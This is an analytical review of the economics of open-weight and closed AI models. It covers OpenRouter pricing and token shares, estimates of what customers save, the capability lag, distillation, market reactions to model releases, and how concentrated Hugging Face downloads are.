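Most of the data used to compare open and closed models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter passes each request to the model's maker or to another company that hosts it, charges a fee of about 5.5%, and publishes how many tokens each model handles.

### Prices at equal ability

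Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, matched OpenRouter's prices with the Intelligence Index, a combination of eight benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For 152 models on sale in December 2025, they estimated an equation of this form:

log(price) = *a* + *b* × index + *c* × open + other characteristics

The price is for a million input tokens, and "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. The other characteristics include how much text the model can take in and, in some versions, its age and its maker. The coefficient on "open", *c*, is estimated at about −2, so an open model costs *e*⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as much as a closed model with the same score, or 87% less. Different versions of the equation give 85% to 91%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the later journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis,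 puts the difference at about 90%.

The price gap between open-weight and closed models remains among models from the same maker, so it does not arise only because the companies that publish weights charge less for everything. But this is a correlation, and openness may not cause the lower prices.

Competition between hosts probably affects the prices of open models. OpenRouter listed 27 hosts and other sellers in November 2024 and 90 a year later. At least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models, while most closed models had a single seller. Weighted by use, open-model prices changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

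Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, attribute the price gap between open and closed models mainly to competition among hosts. Their figures support this only weakly. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price is −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation. Part of that correlation may arise because hosts prefer models that are cheap to run. Outsiders don't know what closed models cost to run, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from open models' lower running costs and how much from the margin that closed companies use to pay for training.

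Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a task, because some models generate far more tokens than others to reach an answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index on several models in mid-2026.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
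| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but testing it cost only 29% less because it wrote about 130 million tokens, compared with a median of 63 million. K3 was also the slowest of the six models. Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, was cheaper to test than either open model. A customer in 2026 therefore couldn't assume that an open model would cost a tenth as much as a closed model of similar quality.

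Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Mozilla puts the fall at about 60-fold, using a blend of input and output prices. Companies with closed models also released cheaper ones during this time, so neither figure measures the effect of openness.

List prices for closed models mostly didn't fall in 2025, as they should have if open models were forcing closed companies to charge less. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. They also found that Anthropic introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers got a better model for about the same price.

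Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80%, and that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Both companies were losing cost-conscious customers to Chinese competitors, most of which publish their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and no study has separated the effects of these two kinds of competition.

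### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Over the summer, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, while open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Among models with the same price and benchmark scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

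Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers would save by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 75% to 67%, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. They recalculated spending as if all of the closed model's use had moved to the better open model. Across four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among the open models, the savings ranged from 57.4% to 80.0% of all spending, with a median of 70.6%.

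Nagle and Yue estimated OpenRouter's 2025 revenue at only about $182 million, so they scaled the result up to the whole market. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures had surveyed companies about their spending in the first half of the year, and they extended its figure to $35.1 billion for all of 2025. Multiplying by 70.6% gives $24.8 billion. Two other estimates of the market's size raise the top of the range to $48.3 billion.

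The market-size figure is a weak point in the savings estimate. Demirer and colleagues cite Menlo's figures, which show spending rising from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If those are annual rates and growth continued at the same pace, companies spent only about $9.5 billion in 2025, and the same calculation gives savings of $6.7 billion.

Nagle acknowledged to Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. A company that changes models has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and reconnect its tools. Part of this cost is one-off, so it could more easily explain why customers put off switching for a few months than why they would pay eight times as much for years. But better models come out so often that a company might have to switch repeatedly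 to get the full savings.

Benchmarks are probably the bigger problem with Nagle and Yue's calculation. Much of the usage it would shift to open models belongs to popular models such as Claude Sonnet 4, and programming accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data. The coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, uses puzzles from programming competitions. A customer who pays for Claude usually wants it to fix something in a large existing program without breaking the rest, and an open model that is better at the puzzles can still be worse at this.

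Reliability and the contractual guarantees sold with closed models matter too. Taboga points out that a downloaded file comes with neither.

Nagle and Yue may also have overestimated what customers paid. They multiplied tokens by list prices, but many companies give a large discount on cached input, which is text the model processed in an earlier request. Coding tools send the same long files repeatedly, so customers using them can pay much less than list price.

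Some of the savings don't depend on open models. Nagle and Yue note that many customers could have switched to a newer, cheaper closed model. They calculated that users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the market if limited to the cheapest closed model of equal quality. This is a better measure of what open models saved their users in 2025, though it excludes people who ran models on their own machines and any effect open models had on the prices of closed models.

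Nagle and Yue describe the $24.8 billion as the value customers put on everything that prices and benchmarks miss. This includes real advantages as well as mistakes, so they do not claim that customers wasted the money. They have met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, which is false if the model runs on the organisation's own machines. They can't tell from the study how much of the total comes from such mistakes.

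### OpenRouter in 2026

Demirer and colleagues report that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December after xAI released a popular closed coding model. They write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, which doesn't match these figures. Nagle and Yue found weekly shares of only 15% to 30% over the summer. The two teams may have classified models or handled free requests differently.

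The change in 2026 was much larger. Taboga estimated the weekly tokens that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

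The remaining 77% in July included some closed models from other companies, but most was probably open. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, ending Google's 51-week lead.

Closed models' token use nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while that of all other models grew almost sixteen-fold. Some customers switched away from closed models. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But much of the growth may have come from new uses that would have been too expensive before. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes earlier research, presented at a workshop, which also found that new models rarely took most of their demand from other makers'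 models.

OpenRouter is too small and unusual to represent the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate its 2025 market share at 0.3% to 1.06%, depending on the measure. It handled a little over 100 trillion tokens that year, about as many as Microsoft's AI platform handled in the second quarter alone. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by August 2026 the host Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter would have needed five days to process that many at its July rate.

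OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and they chose a service that makes switching easy. Large companies often buy closed models directly from the maker or through a cloud provider, so OpenRouter's data probably understate the use of closed models. The data also exclude subscriptions to apps like ChatGPT and open models that people run on their own machines. A Menlo survey cited by The State of AI found a very different split from OpenRouter's, with open models at 11% of large companies' use in 2025, down from 19% the year before.

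### Shares of tokens, revenue and users

Open models' share of tokens can be much larger than their share of revenue. In a typical week in Nagle and Yue's data, open models had about 21% of the tokens and cost an average of 16% as much as closed ones. If closed models cost one unit per token, every 100 tokens would bring in 21 × 0.16 ≈ 3.4 units for open models and 79 for closed ones, so open models would have about 4% of revenue.

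If the 77% of tokens outside the four American companies' closed models in 2026 had sold for an eighth of the price, they would have brought in only about 30% of the revenue. The closed models would have earned the other 70% or so from 23% of the tokens. The price gap has probably changed since 2025, so this is only an illustration.

Market share can also be measured by users, but these shares overlap, since half the developers in SlashData's survey used both open and closed models. They also don't show how much each model is used. A firm that tries Qwen once and uses GPT-5 for everything else counts as a user of both. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's platform using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of the firms using several models sent over 90% of their tokens to a single one.

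The amount of work done per token also varies. A coding agent may use millions of tokens to fix one bug, while a lawyer's question about a contract uses a few thousand and may be worth more. Revenue is a better measure of market power than token counts, as is the number of users for access.

### DeepSeek's price rise

DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its best model permanent in May 2026, then raised prices sharply in August. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, gives the old and new prices per million output tokens.

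| Model | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

The steepest increase was for cached input. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports that V4-Pro's price for this rose 1,100%, from 0.025 yuan per million tokens to 0.3 yuan at peak hours. Even so, Claude Fable 5's output tokens cost more than twelve times as much as V4-Pro's at peak hours.

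DeepSeek more than quadrupled its peak prices for output, even though the weights of its new V4-Pro are available to download (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). Open weights should make a large price rise difficult, because other hosts can offer the same model for less. For this reason, an analyst at KB Securities quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Are AI Stocks Really Overpriced?* had expected DeepSeek to at most double its prices.

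The analyst's reasoning was sound, but competing hosts can't hold the price below their own costs, which were rising. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reported in May that the price of the memory used in AI chips had risen more than sixfold in six months. V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion weights, so a host needs a lot of that memory. DeepSeek's earlier price may also have been too low for anyone to match. Other Chinese companies were raising prices too. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports two increases at Tencent's cloud business and three at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai.

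DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources "more reasonably", and the off-peak discount encourages customers to move work to quieter hours. It was also raising money and preparing to list its shares, so it had reason to show investors higher revenue. Whatever the motive, free weights did not protect customers from a shortage of computing power.

### How far open models lag

The lag between open and closed models is usually measured in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

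lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the date an open model came out and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before it. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. The lag therefore measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, and open models may take more or less time to reach today's best.

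Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of three months. By May 2026, its estimate was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It found a lag of 4.4 months, which means the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could.

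In Mozilla's data, that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch's index, which covers more kinds of task, shows the lag growing slightly instead.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match an early leader in each of three periods, using separate benchmarks for each period. Matching GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 16 months, from March 2023 to July 2024, and matching OpenAI's first reasoning model took 8.5 months. In the latest period, when companies began to sell models as agents that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time halves with each period. This result rests on only three periods and depends on which models and benchmarks they chose.

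The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for hacking and for understanding photographs of half-assembled furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate for hacking.

| Ability | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | Nagle and Yue | First half of 2024 | 27 weeks |
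| Science questions (GPQA) | Nagle and Yue | First half of 2025 | 13 weeks |
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking | Semafor | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which abilities the models have. Mozilla gives two examples where closed models are well ahead. When asked to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. In a test of professional work, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Cloutier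 and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to companies training their models on tasks very similar to public benchmarks.

All of these estimates use release dates, so they understate the lag between finished models. After training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. If an open model matches Fable 5 four months after Fable's release, and its maker finished training it one month before publishing the weights, the lag between the finished models is almost seven months. Counting models that companies use internally and never release would make the lag longer still.

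### Distillation

Open models may be catching up partly by training on closed models' answers, which the closed companies' terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so on an industrial scale. According to Taboga, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, tool use and coding, which later became the strongest areas of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

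These exchanges are too few to replace the first stage of training. If each of Moonshot's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion that Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. But such exchanges could matter a lot in the later stages, where companies train a model on a much smaller set of good examples.

Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that distillation can copy a leading model. The first is that mistakes build up over long tasks. Suppose the copy has a probability *ε* of departing from what the original would do at each step. Over *T* steps, the probability of at least one departure is

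1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵀ

If the copy's error rate per step, *ε*, is 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in a ten-step task and 63% in a hundred-step task. The copy was trained only on examples of what the original does when things go well, so it has not learned how to recover from errors. The original learned to recover because its maker trained it by trial and error and rewarded it for finishing the task.

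The second reason is that companies with closed models show customers only a summary of the models' reasoning. The hidden steps would be the most useful part to copy. The companies also slow down or block accounts that seem to be collecting training data.

The argument about mistakes is strong when a company only distils another company's model. But a company can distil first and then train its model by trial and error, which teaches the model to recover from its own mistakes. DeepSeek relied heavily on this kind of training for R1. Distillation would then save time and money at the start without limiting the final result.

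Distillation might also raise benchmark scores more than it improves performance on real work. In that case, the real lags are longer than the table shows, and customers would have good reason to keep paying for closed models. Nobody has published an experiment that trains a leading open model with and without another company's outputs, so the size of the effect is unknown. Published architectures, better training methods and more spending would also narrow the gap, so the narrowing doesn't prove that distillation occurred.

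### Stock markets after DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices give some idea of which companies investors expected to lose from open models. Taboga compared the days around two Chinese releases.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
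| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |

The overall falls in share prices were almost identical, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. DeepSeek said the main training run for the underlying model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $79 million. Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell the most.

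Kimi K3 was expensive, so it gave investors no similar reason to expect lower demand for chips. It was another strong model, and the shares that fell most were those of Zhipu and MiniMax, which also sell Chinese open-weight models and have no other large business. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish models but earn most of their money elsewhere, and none of their shares fell by more than 1.3%. Taboga concludes that open models move profits between companies more than they eliminate them, and that companies with customers, data centres and other products are the safest.

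This is a plausible reading of very few data points. Both periods were in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these influences and presents the figures as descriptive, not causal. Moonshot also hadn't published K3's weights by 17 July. Investors were reacting to a strong new competitor and a promise of open weights, so the falls don't measure the effect of releasing them.

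The fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips did not come true. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga cites this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper increases its use so much that total consumption of the underlying resource rises. But Nvidia's sales also grew because closed companies were training larger models. Demirer and colleagues are more doubtful than Taboga. They compared hosts that changed their prices for the same model from day to day, so differences in model quality cannot explain their results. A 10% price cut raised a host's tokens by slightly more than 10%. Some of those tokens must have come from other hosts, so the market as a whole probably grew by less. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a causal estimate, but it covers only the short run. Over a year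 or more, companies can build new products around cheap models.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

Björkegren looked for a broader effect in the bond market. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. Rates should also rise if investors expect AI to cause a catastrophe. An earlier study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds instead fell around major AI releases, but nearly all the models it covered were closed.

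Björkegren added open models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. For each type, the study estimated the average change in yields, relative to the usual trend, on every business day from 15 days before a release to 15 days after, and added up the changes. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The effect was close to zero when both types were pooled.

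The difference between the two types, 27 to 30 basis points, persists in most of Björkegren's tests. It remains when individual pairs of releases are left out, and neither the models' quality nor the makers' nationality explains it. The rise around open releases is less certain, because in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the normal trend or from changes around randomly chosen dates.

The pattern has several possible explanations. Open models let many more companies invest in AI, and if they borrowed to do so, interest rates would rise. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. Inflation-protected bonds moved less than ordinary ones, which suggests that changes in expected inflation explain part of the pattern.

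Reading the pattern as an effect of the releases requires assuming that companies choose release dates independently of everything else that moves bond yields. The size of the result makes a causal effect hard to believe. Added up, the 24 closed releases would have lowered 30-year yields by more than three percentage points, and the 23 open ones would have raised them by about three, when long-term yields averaged around 4.25%. AI releases would then be one of the main influences on American interest rates. Yields also began to move about seven business days before a release, which could mean that news leaked or that something else was moving them. The data do show a difference between open and closed releases, but with 47 releases in under three years, coincidence with other economic news remains a serious possibility.

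## How concentrated the use of open models is

Anyone can publish an open-weight model, but developers may all choose the same few. Economists usually measure concentration by each firm's share of sales. Open-weight models are free to download, so researchers use shares of Hugging Face downloads instead.

### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, adds up the squares of all the firms' shares:

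HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here *s*ᵢ is firm *i*'s share as a fraction of the total. A monopoly has an index of 1, and *n* equal firms have an index of 1/*n*. Squaring the shares gives the largest firms most of the weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the firms are. It adds up the differences between every firm's share and every other's, counting each pair twice, and divides by twice the number of firms:

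*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| / 2*n*

It is 0 if all firms are equal and close to 1 if one of many firms has everything. The two measures can rank the same markets differently.

| Market | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| One firm with 50% and fifty with 1% each | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The three-firm market has the higher HHI because nearly all its customers depend on two firms. The 51-firm market has the higher Gini coefficient because one firm is fifty times as large as each of the others.

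The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on whether the calculation includes tiny participants. Adding 997 firms with no customers to the three-firm market would leave the HHI at 0.38 but raise the Gini from 0.20 to 0.998.

In Hugging Face's August 2026 figures, cited by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, 85.6% of repositories had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The Gini coefficient is therefore at least 0.977, however the downloads are spread within each group. But the site has more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网, and 1.5% of three million is 45,000. If those 45,000 were equally popular, the HHI would be only about 0.00002. The 99.2% figure is so high mostly because uploading a model is easy, so the site has many models that almost nobody downloads.

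Download shares by publisher are more useful than shares by repository, since one company may have hundreds of repositories. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* finds that 50 publishers account for 80.22% of downloads.

### Downloads from 2020 to 2025

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user, per model, per day, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

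Some old models still had implausibly high counts. For example, software tests for the inference program vLLM automatically download OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses. For most of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and the United States as a whole had over 60%. By 2025 the three companies' share was marginal. Longpre and colleagues also examined 2,875 of the most popular models by hand and found that the types of publisher had changed.

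| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week together accounted for 49.6% of downloads. In March 2026, Hugging Face misreported this figure as the share of downloads from the top 200 models alone.

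Longpre and colleagues give HHI values of about 0.3 and 0.6 for 2021, apparently 0.6 for publishers and 0.3 for countries, but the two are probably swapped. An HHI of 0.6 for publishers would require one publisher to have at least 60% of downloads, which is as much as Google, Meta and OpenAI had together at their peak. If the United States had over 60% of downloads, the HHI for countries must have been above 0.36.

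The paper lists the ten largest publishers for the year to August 2025, which together had 53.4% of downloads. The squares of their shares add up to 0.046. The remaining publishers had at most 2.2% each, so they could add at most about 0.01. By this measure, concentration had fallen from roughly 0.3 to about 0.05, although Longpre and colleagues found that it began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. Those two had 14% of downloads that year. China's share reached 17.1%, just ahead of the United States with 15.8%.

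Much of the fall came from the growth of image generators. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and thousands of hobbyists published versions of it for particular artistic styles. Among the 2,875 popular models, image generators went from 0.3% of downloads up to 2022 to 27.9% in 2023, while text generators fell from 21.0% to 11.0%. Image generators do not compete with Google's language models, such as BERT, so their success lowers Google's share of all downloads without giving anyone an alternative to those models.

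### Crediting the base model

The largest publisher by downloads in the year to August 2025, with 16.4% of the total, was the community account of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Such accounts mainly publish compressed or converted copies of models that others trained. Two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, had another 8%. One of comfy's most popular files was a repackaged copy of Wan 2.1, a video model from Alibaba.

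Longpre and colleagues also calculated shares in which each download counts towards the original model. According to the later revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they traced each derivative back through its parents to a model with no known parent, and credited that model's publisher and country. If a derivative had several parents, they used the first one listed. If its publisher named no parent, they credited the derivative's own publisher and country.

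Crediting downloads to the developer of the base model instead of the publisher can move them between companies and even countries. DeepSeek published six smaller models that it made by training four Qwen models and two Llama models on R1's answers. All six count as DeepSeek's if the publisher gets the credit, but otherwise four count as Alibaba's and two as Meta's, which makes those two American.

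Crediting downloads of copies to the makers of the base models could raise or lower measured concentration. If all of the LM Studio account's downloads were copies of Qwen models, Qwen's share would rise from 4.6% to 21.0%, and the HHI would increase. If the downloads were instead spread equally across copies of models from dozens of makers, the account's large share would be divided among them, and the HHI would fall.

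Both methods are valid, but crediting the base model is more useful for identifying who could restrict the supply of new models. If the LM Studio account closed, somebody else could compress the same models within days, but few organisations could replace the company that trained them. Repackagers still influence which models ordinary users can run easily.

### Disclosure of training data

The share of downloads that went to models with named, public training data fell from 79.3% in the years up to 2022 to 39% in 2025. The share for models whose developers disclosed nothing rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. This is the study's main evidence that openness itself has declined, but the rules for classifying models somewhat exaggerate the decline.

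Longpre and colleagues told the people classifying the models to consider only the data used to make a derivative, and to mark the derivative "not disclosed" if its page mentioned no new data. A compressed copy of a fully documented model can therefore count as undisclosed, even though compression often uses no training data. Compressed models went from 0% to 12.2% of downloads over the same period, so they could account for up to 12 points of the 33-point rise in the share of undisclosed models. The true figure is probably lower, because many are copies of models such as Llama and Qwen, whose makers hadn't published their data either.

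Most of the remaining fall seems real, and about half of the total fall had happened by 2023, before DeepSeek and Qwen became popular. Longpre and colleagues originally wrote that open-weight models had overtaken "truly open source" ones for the first time in 2025. The revision limits this claim to documentation of training data. This is more accurate because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires code.

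### Language models since 2023

Lambert and Brand track only about 1,500 models that generate text, which avoids mixing different products. They leave out image generators and the small models that only sort or search text. Their totals begin in November 2023. The table adds the HHI for the three regions.

| | Total to March 2025 | Total to March 2026 | Added in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million (29%) | 1,150 million (56%) | 1,053 million (62%) |
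| United States | 177 million (52%) | 723 million (36%) | 546 million (32%) |
| Europe | 65 million (19%) | 163 million (8%) | 98 million (6%) |
| HHI by region | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Qwen had 942.1 million of these downloads by March 2026, or 46%, and Llama had 476.0 million, or 23%. These two shares alone contribute 0.27 to the HHI, which is already well above the threshold in the merger guidelines. In one passage, Lambert and Brand also give a total of "over 3 billion", which does not match their regional figures and would put Qwen's share at about 31%.

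Meta lost its lead quickly. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads, and gained roughly four times as many as Llama over the next six months. Llama's share of newly published derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Google also overtook Meta, with 418 million downloads from January to mid-August 2026, compared with Meta's 227 million.

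In February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as eight other leading makers combined. The month was unusual because Alibaba had just released Qwen 3.5. In December Qwen had 87.5 million, and the eight other makers that Lambert and Brand name had 61.3 million combined. Those eight don't include Google or Microsoft, so Qwen's lead over the whole field was smaller than this comparison suggests.

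Most of the newer companies have attracted relatively few downloads. Nvidia, Ai2, IBM and the other recent American entrants had about 56 million between them, 6% of Qwen's total. Interconnects likewise describes adoption of Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as quite limited. More companies now publish models, but downloads have not so far become more evenly spread.

A change in method may have exaggerated Qwen's rise. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the daily download counts through July 2025, but added up the raw counts from August. Qwen passed Llama just after the change, though China had overtaken the United States just before it. The raw counts may favor Qwen because automatic downloads are most common for small models, and Qwen's most popular models are small. But Qwen's later lead is too large for the change to explain all of it, and Qwen's share of new derivatives also rose.

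### Why the sources disagree

Published estimates of China's share range from about a sixth to more than half.

| Source | Period | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | New models of all kinds, repeat downloads removed | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | 2025 | Popular new models, apparently with repeat downloads | 44.2% | 27.9% |
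| Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | Downloads on its site | 41% | – |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | Language models only | 56% | 36% |

The figures in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* come from the same project as those of Longpre and colleagues, but apparently from its public dashboard, which cannot remove repeat downloads in the same way. They include 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models alone, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole site in five years. China's share is higher in these figures, probably in part because automated systems repeatedly download small Chinese models.

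In the paper, Longpre and colleagues did not assign individual users to countries, for privacy reasons. Models from these users received 33.8% of downloads, and models from international or online groups received another 23.8%. Excluding both categories raises China's share from 17.1% to about 40%. China's total does not include a fine-tuned Llama model published by a Chinese student or a fine-tuned Qwen model published by an American.

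In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models, a count that includes Hugging Face and other sites, such as its own model library, ModelScope. Rai compares this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those figures cover only Hugging Face. Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads there in 2026, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. That is about five times Google's figure, compared with seven times in Rai's comparison.

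Filters that remove automatic downloads can also remove real use. The sentence-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it is several years old, so the one-year rule excludes all of these downloads, including those from working search engines. The rule also counts against companies that rarely release new models. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, but its downloads stopped counting in July 2025. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that concentration still falls and then rises again with a six-month limit or no limit, so the general trend does not depend on the one-year limit.

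Download counts miss use through hosting services or from a company's own stored copy, and filtering the data cannot correct for this. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, a month after its release, but did not have a comparable number of downloads. The download records also leave out models that their publishers have since deleted or made private.

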